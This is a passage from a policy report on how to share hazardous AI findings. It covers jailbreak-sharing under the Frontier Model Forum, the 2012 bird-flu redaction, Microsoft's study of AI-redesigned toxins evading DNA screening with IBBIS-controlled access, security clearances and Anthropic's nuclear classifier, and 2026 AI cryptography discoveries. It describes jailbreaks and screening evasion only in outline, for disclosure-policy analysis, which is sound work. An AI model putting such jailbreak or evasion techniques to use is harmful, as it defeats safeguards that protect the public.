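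The guidelines allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a set time, "e.g., 12 months". That is four times as long as Project Zero gives software vendors, though wider sharing needn't mean publication. A time limit stops a slow developer from keeping its competitors uninformed indefinitely. It works less well as a rule for publishing, because a jailbreak that still works after a year is no safer to publish than it was on the first day. At the deadline, an unfixed jailbreak could instead move from the private tier to trusted networks, with its prompts kept unpublished until the affected models are protected or out of use.

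The time limit applies only to vulnerabilities. Private datasets have no time limit, which seems right when they contain hazardous knowledge. The contractor's chemical text would need the same treatment.

### Who is left out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three broad conditions. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, must have published safety guidelines and review processes that could delay a release, and must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. A model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company some months behind the leaders could meet the first condition.

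Smaller developers mostly can't share jailbreaks through the Forum. Many adapt somebody else's model, so they may inherit its weaknesses without receiving the warnings. A member could tell its own customers about a jailbreak, but small companies that build on a non-member's model have no such contact with a member. SpaceXAI, which builds large models, isn't a member either. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that SpaceXAI systematically shared information about failures with other companies.

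The forum's conditions don't exclude makers of downloadable models, and Meta, a member, has released several. But Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the June hearing that no frontier model with downloadable weights came from the United States, so the strongest ones came from outside the membership. Their makers could still use a shared jailbreak to train the next version. Government channels may not reach these makers either. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models to big companies while largely leaving out open-source developers.

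Chinese companies are the hardest to include. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba must report illegal content and user misuse to Chinese authorities, but these rules are mainly about controlling information and don't connect the companies to American developers. Forum members may fear that a warning would reach the Chinese state or breach export controls, and some use the Forum to catch Chinese companies copying their models. But if the contractor's prompts also work on a Chinese model, someone planning an attack can use that model instead. A short warning sent through governments might at least lead the developer to test for the weakness, even if it left out the prompts.

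Academics and independent testers can't join because they don't build frontier models. The biology guidelines mention trusted researchers, but the agreement gives them no way to join. The contractor would have to report to one member and hope that it told the others. An NDA that bars the contractor from speaking wouldn't necessarily stop the developer from telling other members, but the contractor might never find out whether the developer had told them.

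### Plans to expand

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build channels with governments as needed. In May it was still exploring the government channels, and in June Meserole listed the same six members. As of September 10, the Forum's *Publications* page showed no new member since 2024 and no announcement that either plan had begun.

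The Forum has been more open about how to judge severity. It has released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks, and its staff are taking public comments until December 21, 2026. They plan to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which matters because companies have so far graded reports by their own criteria. A shared rating would also let members agree in advance to share any jailbreak above a certain level with all six companies.

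Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a separate organisation. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates U.S. brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, and would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without a similar regulator above it, the new body could standardise what companies report, but the government might still depend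 on what they chose to pass on.

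## Redaction and tiered access in biology: bird flu in 2012 and AI-designed toxins in 2025

The Forum's biology tiers depend on someone being able to get the restricted details to the people who need them. In 2012 the U.S. government tried and failed to arrange such access for two papers on bird flu, and both were published in full. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study of AI-designed toxins without its most hazardous data, after a non-profit had agreed to vet anyone who asked for that data.

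### What the bird flu papers were to leave out

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but it kills about 60% of those it infects. In 2011 two teams with U.S. government funding made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*.

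The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both manuscripts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, announced the board's advice on December 20, 2011. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) adds that the cuts covered data that would help someone make the same viruses by another route, so the journals would have to remove the list of mutations as well as the laboratory procedure. The board also wanted the teams to add an explanation of the work's health benefits and safety precautions.

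In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to publish the idea and withhold the data. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and governments could start preparing once they knew it could. Twenty-two board members defended this position in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed on the recommendation unanimously and called it unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the same board had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus.

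The advice wasn't binding, and the journals' editors would consider the cuts only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full details. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal would probably comply on that condition, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. NIH promised a secure system to share them with people who had "a legitimate need". Those people would have included staff at laboratories that monitor flu in animals and people, who could check their samples for the mutations.

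### Why the full version could not reach them

By late March 2012 the government had no system for sharing the details with some people and not others. According to the NSABB report, officials told the board they were still looking for one, but Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, remembered being told that legal and security obstacles made it impossible. Either way, the practical choice was now to publish everything or nothing, as WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains.

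Export controls were a large part of the problem. They restrict sending abroad technology that could help make weapons, including some information. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption and could no longer freely discuss the work or share the redacted material with colleagues overseas. Even the board needed special licences from the U.S. and Dutch governments before foreign experts at its March meeting could read the revised papers. Those experts got paper copies and had to hand them back.

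A system limited to Americans would have been little use, because the countries where H5N1 circulates needed the information most. Under a 2011 World Health Organization agreement, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and those who receive them share the resulting benefits. The organisation warned in December 2011 that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. A government that sent samples and was then refused the findings would have had good reason to stop sending samples.

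### The votes of March 2012

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the arguments on each side.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
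|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the details? | No. The mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes, in Fouchier's case. His virus appeared to spread that way and to be as harmful as the natural strain. |
| Would they help to monitor flu? | Yes. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could improve monitoring and the choice of vaccines. | Not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and looking for laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. |
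| Would secrecy damage cooperation between countries? | Yes. The United States might seem to be withholding information that protects health. | Cooperation was essential, but publishing was unlikely to bring its full benefits soon. |

The first disagreement was about what a single manuscript showed, much as the government and Anthropic later disagreed about one jailbreak report. Even specialists with full access may not agree on how dangerous something is. The board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

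It's hard to say how much the missing access system contributed to the reversal, because several other things had changed since December. The board had seen unpublished data on H5N1 in the field and heard a classified security briefing. One of the researchers had also clarified that the mutated virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Kawaoka thought members had changed their minds because they better understood the health benefits, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Michael Osterholm, a board member, accused NIH of slanting the meeting and "kicking the can down the road". CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that NIH denied this and said it was still working on a secure way to share sensitive findings.

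The majority said Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. All 18 voting members agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive findings to selected people.

Collins accepted the board's advice in April (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). The Dutch government kept its export restrictions on Fouchier's work longer, although Fouchier and his lawyers believed the exemption for basic research applied. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

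### Four tests for restricting a finding

That November, the board's draft report listed four features of H5N1 research that might justify restricting it:

1. The research creates a strain that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing, weak or in short supply.
4. Someone could misuse the findings with little further information and with expertise and materials that are easy to get.

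The board left open whether a study needed all four features, and said that one severe enough risk might outweigh the rest. It also suggested delaying publication until countermeasures were widely available, which amounts to an embargo.

These tests transfer fairly well to AI incident reports. The fourth is close to the concept of uplift, and the third separates the contractor's prompts, which a developer can block, from the chemical text. A correct recipe would keep meeting the third test unless someone found a good defence against the weapon itself. But the report left the design of a system for sharing withheld details to later discussion.

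### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft faced a similar problem with a flaw in the screening of DNA orders. Scientists who want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Most of these companies use software to compare orders with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens, and staff review any matches.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could get past this check. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available tools to produce thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. The variants kept the toxin's predicted structure, but the screening software at two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, did not recognise them.

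Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 variants of a toxin and found that the program caught almost none. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that at a workshop, a biosecurity official from the National Security Council who was holding a copy of the first write-up advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

The team then ran a larger study to see whether the problem went beyond ricin. It covered 72 proteins: 62 toxins, mostly under export control, and ten viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the number of redesigned versions at roughly 76,000. The team tested four screening tools, which flagged nearly all the original proteins. Results for the redesigned versions varied widely, and some tools flagged hardly any of the versions most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian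 and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the average detection rate for these versions was 97% after the software makers updated their tools.

The remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, because nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic. The team worked entirely on computers and used predicted structures to pick out the variants most likely to work. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing a working toxin from a design takes expertise, equipment, time and money. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current AI tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated software and still keep it working.

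### A quick repair and a slow publication

The team copied coordinated disclosure from software security, and had to decide whom to tell before it could start repairs. Beal thought that someone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. He told Microsoft that there was no use in withholding information from people who effectively had it already. This applies a test of uplift to people, and it would suit jailbreaks too. An experienced tester who could find a similar jailbreak in an afternoon gains little from reading the contractor's prompts, whereas an official with no technical background might gain a lot and need them less.

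Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first repair within a week or two. Members of the team then worked in confidence to check that the repairs also caught other redesigned proteins. The confidential work took ten months in all, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Around July 2024, the team gave members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) the details of the flaw and told them where to get the updated software. The IGSC's more than 40 member companies compete with each other but cooperate on screening. A preprint followed in December 2024, and the paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

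The team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish, not fixing the flaw. Wittmann estimated that the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. With PHP, by contrast, the public advisory came out with the patch. A software patch usually removes most of the reason for secrecy, but the redesigned sequences would remain hazardous wherever a DNA company used old software or none. Experts also gave the team contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, and others thought the possible consequences were too severe to share anything.

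The delay made the paper less current. The AI tools it tested were two years old when it appeared, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. But the companies that needed the data to repair their software already had it, so the delay mostly affected other researchers.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The reviewers wanted some of the withheld details, and the team needed a way to provide them without publishing them.

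### How the IBBIS scheme works

The solution was to give the hazardous material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead there and a co-author of the paper, said on the podcast that the team asked what someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would make that easier. Much of the material passed this test, and the final paper includes a lot of information that the preprint had left out, but three kinds of material did not pass.

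| Restricted material | Why the team held it back |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | They would save someone the work of setting up the AI tools |
| The same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software flagged | They would also show which designs escape detection |
| The complete software for producing and testing variants | It would let someone make new variants with little effort |

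The second row is relevant to AI reporting bodies because a file of attempted jailbreaks becomes more dangerous once it shows which attempts worked on which models. Storing the prompts and results separately would limit what a thief could learn from either file.

Researchers who want the restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, the applicant gets access after signing a usage agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

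Alexanian said that most people at a recognised institution who have a reason for asking should get access, and that applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons and invites them to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic are less generous to participants in their jailbreak bounties, who often can't see the criteria the companies use to grade their work.

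The scheme also has to last, because the data could stay hazardous for decades. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. If IBBIS closes, a trusted successor is to take over. The rules also allow declassification, so IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided. Microsoft's announcement gives no date or test for this. A fixed date would make little sense for toxin designs, but without a regular review the restrictions could easily stay in place longer than needed. If the study is repeated, as Diggans wants, each repeat would be a good occasion to check whether the old data still needs protection.

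### No figures on who gets access

There appear to be no published figures on how many people have asked for the data, how many IBBIS has approved or refused, or how long the decisions took. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* quotes Alexanian calling the programme "an experiment". Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the experiment is working, or even whether IBBIS approves everyone or no one.

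The scheme has since been used for a second dataset. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test of the updated software. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved in newer versions. The paper again directs readers to IBBIS for the hazardous data. But largely the same team produced both studies, so the second is little evidence of whether other researchers will adopt the arrangement. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was discussing similar schemes with others.

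IBBIS could publish yearly totals of requests, approvals and refusals, with the usual reasons and waiting times, without revealing any sequences. The most informative figure might be how many approved users reproduced or improved on the results, since that was the purpose of giving them access.

### Why the second attempt got further

Redaction requires a working system for sharing the removed details. The NSABB recommended its cuts before anyone had built one, and its plan failed within four months. Microsoft's team had an organisation, rules and money in place to provide access before *Science* published the paper. The journal's editors wanted much the same thing in both cases, some assurance that legitimate researchers could see the removed details.

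The 2025 problem was also easier in several ways. The software makers could fix the flaw and had already seen the evidence, so mainly researchers were still waiting for it. In 2012, flu-monitoring laboratories in many countries were waiting to learn the mutations, and no patch could protect the public from a new flu virus. A scheme that suits a few researchers who can wait for a committee might fail when hundreds of officials need the details within days. The contractor's report falls between these cases, because only a few developers need the prompts, but they need them quickly.

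It isn't clear how the IBBIS scheme deals with export controls. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention them, although IBBIS is in Switzerland and many of the toxins in the study are controlled. The team may well have resolved this privately. Still, the 2012 case suggests that a reporting body should take legal advice before it restricts anything, because the restriction itself can change which rules apply. Otherwise, it may not discover that it needs an export licence until it has to warn a foreign developer who needs the contractor's prompts.

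### Objections to tiered access

Some of the experts Microsoft consulted wanted full publication so that others could check the work and build on it. Replication matters especially for claims about danger, because they can lead to costly rules and few people can test them. Alexanian said that readers had found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained little data. Under tiered access, only approved people can check the evidence, and everyone else has to trust them. That is still better than withholding the evidence entirely. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) describes another study, this one of a common search tool. To avoid an information hazard, that study left out the dangerous sequences the tool had missed.

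Another objection is that IBBIS, which controls access, has a stake in the results. Microsoft paid for the scheme, and Alexanian is an author of both papers, although *Live Science* describes IBBIS as a neutral third party. A researcher who suspects that the results are wrong must ask IBBIS for the data. This doesn't mean that IBBIS would refuse, and its practice of giving reasons offers some protection, but it would be better if committee members with no connection to the studies decided such requests. Researchers without a well-known employer may also find it harder to prove that they are legitimate, as may a foreign university that a reviewer in Geneva doesn't recognise.

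The checks may also stop too few people. IBBIS modelled them partly on how DNA companies vet customers, which has a mixed record. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 companies filled a risky order from a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Khan and Thorat, describing what seems to be the same test, report that the IGSC said the system had worked as intended. They add that companies often check credentials by hand, which is slow and leaves room for error. IBBIS can probably do better, since it handles far fewer requests than a DNA company and has experts examine each one. But a respected employer and a plausible purpose don't prove good intentions, since legitimate scientists do much of the research that could be misused.

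Leaks are the hardest risk to control. Once IBBIS has sent someone a file, it can't ensure they keep it safe or delete it. Each approval makes the scheme more useful but also increases the risk. IBBIS could reduce the risk by letting researchers run their analyses on its computers and take away only the results. That would work for checking the paper's statistics, but less well for someone who needs the sequences to build new screening software.

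### Flaws that several screening tools share

Microsoft's team had to organise its own response because nobody was responsible for handling flaws in DNA screening. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), founded in 2024, is now taking on part of that work. Its members maintain a common definition of the sequences that screening should catch. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes the consortium's plans for handling flaws.

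A typical software flaw is a mistake in one program, but the flaws that researchers have studied most in DNA screening tend to affect several tools at once. One cause is that scientists' understanding of biology changes, so that a sequence nobody worried about turns out to matter. Another is that the tools rely on public databases with errors and inconsistencies.

When DNA screening tools share a flaw, their makers need to hear of it at about the same time and agree on a date to make it public, as with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. DNA screening has one advantage over AI models in that correcting an error in a public database can help every tool that uses it.

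SBRC members have already taken part in coordinated responses, including those to Microsoft's study and to another toxin study led by Ben-Gurion University. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements modelled on standard cybersecurity practice, so members don't have to negotiate terms after someone finds a flaw. It is also setting up a permanent working group to connect the researchers who look for flaws with the people who maintain the tools.

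The remaining weakness is that DNA screening is largely voluntary. Alexanian and colleagues can coordinate the makers of screening tools, but a DNA company that doesn't screen its orders has no tool to patch. Publishing the redesigned sequences is also riskier while such companies exist, however well the other companies' tools now work.

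## Security clearances: nuclear tests of AI models and the 2026 cryptography findings

IBBIS can refuse to send someone a file, but it has little power over an approved researcher who passes the file on. Governments protect their own secrets more forcefully, by vetting people and prosecuting those who leak. A person who passes the vetting gets a security clearance, which makes them eligible to receive classified information. U.S. officials have used this system to test whether AI models know nuclear secrets. In late 2026 they were considering using it for AI research on breaking encryption.

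### How the clearance system works

An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 defines three levels of classified information by the damage a leak could do.

| Level | Expected effect of a leak on national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. The contractor needs its own clearance too, and officials look at foreign ownership when deciding whether to grant it. The applicant fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide whether anything makes the applicant unreliable or open to pressure.

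The holder must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the need-to-know rule still applies. For example, a weapons engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no right to browse reports from spies abroad.

The government also lets people open the most sensitive files only in approved rooms, where phones are banned, and on networks separate from the public internet. If someone pastes a secret into an ordinary email, security staff have to trace and clean every machine it reached. A reporting body with a web form and a shared inbox could face the same problem after one careless submission.

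People who break the rules can lose their clearance and their job, and under the Espionage Act they can go to prison for up to ten years on each count. By comparison, someone who ignores a Traffic Light Protocol label usually risks only losing the group's trust.

The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a company's discovery doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. The contractor's chemical text would start out unclassified, but a government chemist's assessment of it might be classified.

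### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act kept with a revised definition. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, except facts that the government has released from it. Such information is secret even if no official has marked it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In its regulations, the Energy Department claims the power to classify this information even when private individuals work it out without government help.

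Suppose the contractor had asked about nuclear weapons, and the model had answered with a correct design detail that is still secret. On a literal reading of the law, the answer would become Restricted Data as soon as the model generated it, and so would any report quoting it. The contractor would have no way of knowing this. Someone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result. Someone who reported the answer in good faith would probably not meet either condition, but everyone who received the report would be storing material they had no authority to hold.

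It isn't clear that courts would accept this reading. In March 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, which is roughly what a model does when it combines public facts into a secret one. Six months later other people published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no appeal court ruled on whether information from a private citizen can be born secret.

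The law also makes it hard to tell the person who reported an output whether it was dangerous. Officials who know the answer generally refuse to comment on public nuclear claims, because confirming a secret reveals it. A chatbot's answer may mix correct and incorrect statements that an outsider can't tell apart, so an expert who marked the errors would make an unreliable text useful.

This applies to chemistry as well. If the reporting body's chemist returned the contractor's text with notes on which steps would work, the annotated copy would be more hazardous than the original. The chemist should send back only a severity rating and keep any necessary notes separate from the text.

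### Controlled but unclassified information

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is a category between classified and public information. A 2010 executive order introduced it to replace more than 100 labels that agencies had invented individually. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, and agencies can handle CUI in ordinary offices and on protected commercial networks.

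CUI includes some details of how nuclear sites are guarded, export-controlled technology, and weaknesses in critical infrastructure that companies report voluntarily. The rules for infrastructure reports look the most useful for AI incidents. Under a 2002 law, qualifying reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and nobody may use them directly in a civil lawsuit against a company that submitted them in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps AI developers quiet, and this protection would address that fear. It is uncertain whether a report of a jailbreak of a general-purpose chatbot would qualify.

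CUI is weaker than classification in two respects. Its rules apply only to agencies and their contractors, so they don't restrict what a developer does with its own copy of a report. The penalties for mishandling are also usually limited to workplace discipline or contract remedies. Agencies can add a marking that bars foreigners from access, but this would bring back one of the main drawbacks of clearances.

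### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic used this middle category to build a safeguard against secrets that its own staff couldn't read. The company wanted to know whether Claude could help someone make a nuclear weapon, but its engineers had no access to the right answers. The government's experts couldn't type their questions into the public chatbot, because a well-chosen question can reveal what the expert knows.

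In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the U.S. nuclear stockpile. The company placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA staff could question it freely. NNSA staff also tested later models and gave Anthropic general feedback, but neither side has published what Claude got right.

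After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of topics and technical details that help separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic has described the list as controlled but not classified. Engineers without clearances could therefore use it to build a classifier that flags conversations about making weapons but not those about nuclear power, medicine or history.

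Neither side could show the other real conversations to test the classifier, because the NNSA's test sessions were secret and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic instead wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless. In results from August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

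These figures measure missed threats better than false alarms. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, roughly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. Even a test with 400 prompts would have included only about 100 harmless ones, and with no false alarms among 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system that reviews conversation summaries classified as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

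Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told *Wired* that the NNSA's tests may have proved little. If Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, a poor performance would show only that the model lacked the information, not that the testers had asked the right questions. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but it is less damaging to the classifier, because the experts could draw on their knowledge of weapons as well as on Claude's answers. Outsiders can't settle the matter while the list and the test results remain restricted.

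The arrangement worked because NNSA staff turned secret knowledge into something less sensitive before sharing it. A chemist could do the same with the contractor's report by sending developers a list of warning signs for their filters and leaving out the chemical text. Developers would still need the prompts for testing.

### The cryptography findings

The second case began in 2026, when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the U.S. standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

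The companies had reported their findings to the government long before. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

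The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Accounts differ on what the companies did. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei considered it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it says that the two companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and are withholding their methods and exact timelines. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop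 their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A reporting body handles a jailbreak by restricting access to the finding. A pause goes further by preventing new findings, which for jailbreaks would mean telling testers to stop looking.

The NSA is also weighing longer-term rules. Reuters' sources say these could require U.S. clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

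Giving the government a first look at research has a precedent. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. A clearance requirement would be much stricter, because it would restrict who may do the research.

### What the public learned

On December 2, NSA (2026) advised operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency cited discoveries by AI companies and warned of a "significant threat", but did not name any company or affected algorithm. The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

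People had trouble working out what the warning meant. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear whether it referred to separate research Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several older encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say whether anyone had weakened them. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts stressed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Reuters reported a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

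Some of this confusion was avoidable. On December 5 the companies explained that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. Neither statement helps an attacker much, and the government could probably have made both on December 2. Whether to name the weakened algorithm was a harder decision, because naming it would have shown attackers where to look.

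Secrecy did less harm to defenders here than it would with a jailbreak. A bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with its old system, but an AI developer usually can't block a jailbreak it hasn't seen. But switching is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines forward by several years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. An embargo lasting until everyone had switched would be far longer than any in ordinary software security.

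The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Switching encryption systems can't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. Keeping the details of an attack secret has some value for those messages even if it only delays the attack, because many secrets matter less after a few years.

### The lattice papers went to outside experts

Anthropic handled its lattice results differently, sending them on November 16 to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries. Anthropic also informed the government. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG launched amid online rumours about AI and encryption.

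The reviewers published their assessment two weeks later, on the day the results came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new method would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best attacks already known. The method matters mainly because it shows that security would grow more slowly than expected if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way. The group advised continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level that each use allows.

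CIRG lists 21 members, including cryptographers at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. Its assessment mentions no clearances, and requiring them would have made a review by such a group much slower or impossible. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an attack that nobody can carry out is much safer to circulate than a practical one. Still, the review shows that outside experts can judge severity within two weeks, which the government and Anthropic failed to do together during the Fable 5 dispute.

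The group also wants AI companies to say which systems they tried and failed to break, and how much effort they spent. That would give the public more reason to trust those systems. But if a company lists every system it failed to break, readers will notice which ones are missing. While a weakness remains secret, reporting only on the new standards would be safer.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

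Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about details but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a threat and respond. But people trust cryptography because experts have openly tried to break it for decades, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement.

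The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. Independent discovery seems likely, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months, much as several teams found the same PHP flaw. A Reuters source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

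The best argument for a pause is that it would leave fewer discoveries to steal. If Chinese spies can break into an American AI company, they could get its discoveries before Chinese researchers make them independently. Defenders also already know the remedy for the older systems, so they would learn little from another attack on them. They would learn more from attacks on the post-quantum standards, which everyone is being urged to adopt and which researchers need to keep testing. A narrower pause could cover practical attacks on the older systems and let work on the new standards continue.

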